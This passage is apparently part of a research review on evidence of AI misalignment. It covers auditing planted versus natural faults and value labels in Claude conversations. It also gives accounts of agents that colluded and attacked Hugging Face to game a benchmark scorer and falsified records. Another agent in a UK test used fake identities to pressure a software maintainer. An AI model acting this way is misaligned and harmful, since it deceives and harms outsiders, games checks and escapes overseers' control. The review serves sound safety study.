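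Shenoy and colleagues have the most direct evidence, from tests of two AuditBench faults. When they added the faults after training the adapter, it revealed them in 22% and 26% of replies. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the faults were already in the model they had used to make all the copies. A natural fault would be more like this second case, because it belongs to the model that everyone starts from.

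Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, while training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. Much of what researchers know about planted faults may therefore apply only to faults planted with artificial text.

Natural faults may be easier to detect than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, and most models with natural faults have had no such training. A model that learned to flatter because graders liked flattery will flatter the auditor too. But a sociopathic system would have its own reasons to hide. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault such a system would most resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing each auditing method on models made in many different ways.

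## Observation of deployed systems and real incidents

Field evidence comes from ordinary use and from accidents. It involves real people, in situations that nobody designed to draw out misbehaviour. But other conditions vary too, and we seldom know how many chances a model had to do harm. If the refund model wrongly refuses 30 customers in a month, the shop needs to know whether the model handled 40 valid claims or 40,000. The shop also can't tell from the refusals whether the model would have paid if the shop had kept a log.

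### Values in ordinary conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025, *Values in the Wild*) took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written most of the replies, then listed the values that each reply stated or implied. If a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". To protect privacy, the team did not read the conversations and dropped any label that came from only a few of them.

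This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These also varied least across contexts, while others depended heavily on the subject. "Healthy boundaries", for example, came up mostly in relationship advice. Claude supported the user's own values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%, typically when someone wanted harmful or explicit material.

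Antisocial values such as "dominance" and "amorality" each appeared in less than 0.16% of conversations, and most appeared in about 0.01%, or roughly 31 of the 308,210. They clustered in particular tasks, and Huang and colleagues suspected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's limits. They passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams. If they were right, these replies show how users can get the model to abandon its usual character, but not how it behaves without such prompts.

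The low rate is weak evidence of friendliness, because Claude had nothing to gain by harming someone in most of these conversations. Its resistance to harmful requests is a little more informative, but post-training rewards that too.

The count also depends on a model's judgement at every step. Human reviewers found that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time, which leaves 12 errors in every 1,000. A label that appears once in 10,000 conversations could consist largely of errors, or be missing from many conversations where it belongs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to see helpfulness in Claude's replies. A convincing lie would be even harder to count, because a model that sees only the conversation may label it "transparency". The privacy rule also removes the rare, unusual events that matter most in a search for severe misconduct,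 so investigators need the complete record of particular cases to study them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a task from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent is given a target program and must retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited that way.

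OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the records on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual filters against cyberattacks. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

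Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the targets. They did not simply submit these flags, because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks each task, would check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

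To look at motives in more detail, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
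| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to label each agent with one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives are often hard to separate, and that they had no time to check the labels closely.

Earlier accounts had favoured the explanation that the agents were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they wanted answers from Hugging Face's datasets and may not even have considered this cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' chains of thought are evidence against the suggestion that they didn't consider it cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and the investigators found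 no agent that thought the attack was part of its task.

The chains of thought don't rule out a search for answers, though. Agents began looking for a way into Hugging Face when one of them sought a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks, which could have held solutions as well as clues about scoring. The 100 agents in the table joined after others had found a way in, and may have had different reasons from the agents that started the effort.

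### How far the motive rests on the agents' own words

The agents' behaviour is part of the evidence that they were concerned with the scorer. They kept working after they could generate the flags, which makes little sense if they only wanted answers. Before the attack began, they had also spent more than a day on joint projects to fool the scorer or disguise how they had obtained their flags.

The figures in the table, however, come from chains of thought, which can omit what influenced a decision. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many had no clear idea of how it would help them. With participation this high, the agents may have joined mainly because others did, and written down the scorer merely as a sensible reason. Or they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One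 researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some cases.

A variant of the planted-cue test could distinguish between these explanations. Testers would show new agents a simulated message board with the same information about the scorer and the same opportunity to attack, but without the signs that hundreds of others were taking part. If far fewer agents attacked while giving the same reasons as before, the example of others influenced the original agents more than their stated reasons suggest.

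Deliberate concealment in the chains of thought seems less likely than confabulation. The agents planned openly to falsify the record of their actions, and apparently took no precautions against the scorer reading their reasoning. Training models on their chains of thought could teach them to write acceptable reasons, but OpenAI tries to avoid such training.

The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but doubt they would have noticed if it had lied. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of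 the transcripts, though all the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry and agreed its seven questions with the investigators, adding one of its own. It could also remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* at the online forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access that American transport accident investigators get. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and this was a greater obstacle to establishing motive. They could read what the model had done but couldn't test whether it would do the same in a different situation.

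### Restraint, and loyalty to other agents

The agents sometimes held back. One identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to do either, but it continued to take part in the attack. A third asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent complied.

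Such cases were rare. More typically, an agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, but they didn't look for one.

The agents were much more considerate towards one another. They shared discoveries freely, and some ran experiments that could only help others, at the risk of failing their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues looked for free-riding, in which an agent benefits from shared work without contributing, and noticed none. At first sight, this isn't how we would expect a sociopathic system to behave.

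But many of the volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they believed they had little to lose. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents sometimes pressured the volunteers heavily. One agent that still expected to pass called off its experiment after estimating that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Most of the agents were also copies of the same model, and copies may cooperate because they reason alike. Their loyalty to one another is weak evidence of how they would treat people, and they showed no comparable consideration for the staff of Hugging Face.

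### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17.

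In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to post a comment from a second account a few minutes after its own so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This leaves little doubt that the agent meant to deceive a person, whereas the agents at OpenAI had mostly tried to fool an automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

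The agent's view of that person is less clear. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI calls the evidence mixed and says it can't be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

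AISI's figures include the number of runs, which most field evidence lacks. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, though, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. At OpenAI, the 700 attackers made up 58% of the agents on the message board. If the company had launched 20,000 agents (its exact figure is not public), the attackers would be 3.5% of the total. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the tendency to attack, since most agents never found the board, and those that did had often gone looking for a way to cheat.

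### Sociopathic, over-zealous or confused

Confusion about what was real explains little of the Hugging Face attack. One agent called what it had found a "massive real HF security breach artifact", and the agent that spared the machines treated damage to them as an ethical matter. Confusion is more plausible in the British case, but that agent may have concluded that "the developers are part of the test" because this suited a plan it already had.

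Anthropic tried to reproduce cybersecurity incidents involving its models in simulated environments. The models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in those tests. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on separate evaluations of recklessness and biased reasoning. The reproductions therefore don't show whether it would stop if it believed real people were involved. To test whether a model believes a situation is simulated because that belief is convenient, researchers could give it equally strong evidence that the situation is real in two versions of a task, one where the harmful route is useful and one where it isn't. If the model called the situation simulated more often when the harmful route was useful, the goal of finishing the task would be biasing its judgement.

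Over-zealousness fits both records better. The agents at OpenAI usually had impossible tasks, and their attempts to pass led to the attack. In several AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But AISI also saw such behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks do not fully explain it. The agents at OpenAI had explicit instructions to use only the specified weakness, whereas AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering or limit their use of the internet.

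An over-zealous system may still be sociopathic in the sense used here. It fits the definition, even without malice, if its only goal is to pass the test and it respects others' interests only as long as they don't get in the way. The record largely fits that description, since most agents wrote no objection that changed what they did. The few acts of restraint are evidence against complete indifference, but they came from a handful of agents, and nobody knows how many others faced the same choices.

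Testers could get better evidence by repeating the situation in simulation and changing one feature at a time. They could make the task solvable, or let an agent report that it is impossible without losing marks. If the attacks stopped, pressure to finish the task was probably the main cause. Testers could also keep the task impossible and raise the harm to outsiders. An over-zealous system that has some concern for people should stop at some point as the harm increases.

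Training records could show where the tendency came from. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack and that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In its *Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI (2026) plans changes to both early training and reinforcement learning. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done worse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to study both questions, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the misconduct. If training had often given full reward to agents that broke rules to finish a task, the attack would look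 like a learned habit of finishing by any means. Only further tests could show whether the model would still act on such a habit when people would get hurt.
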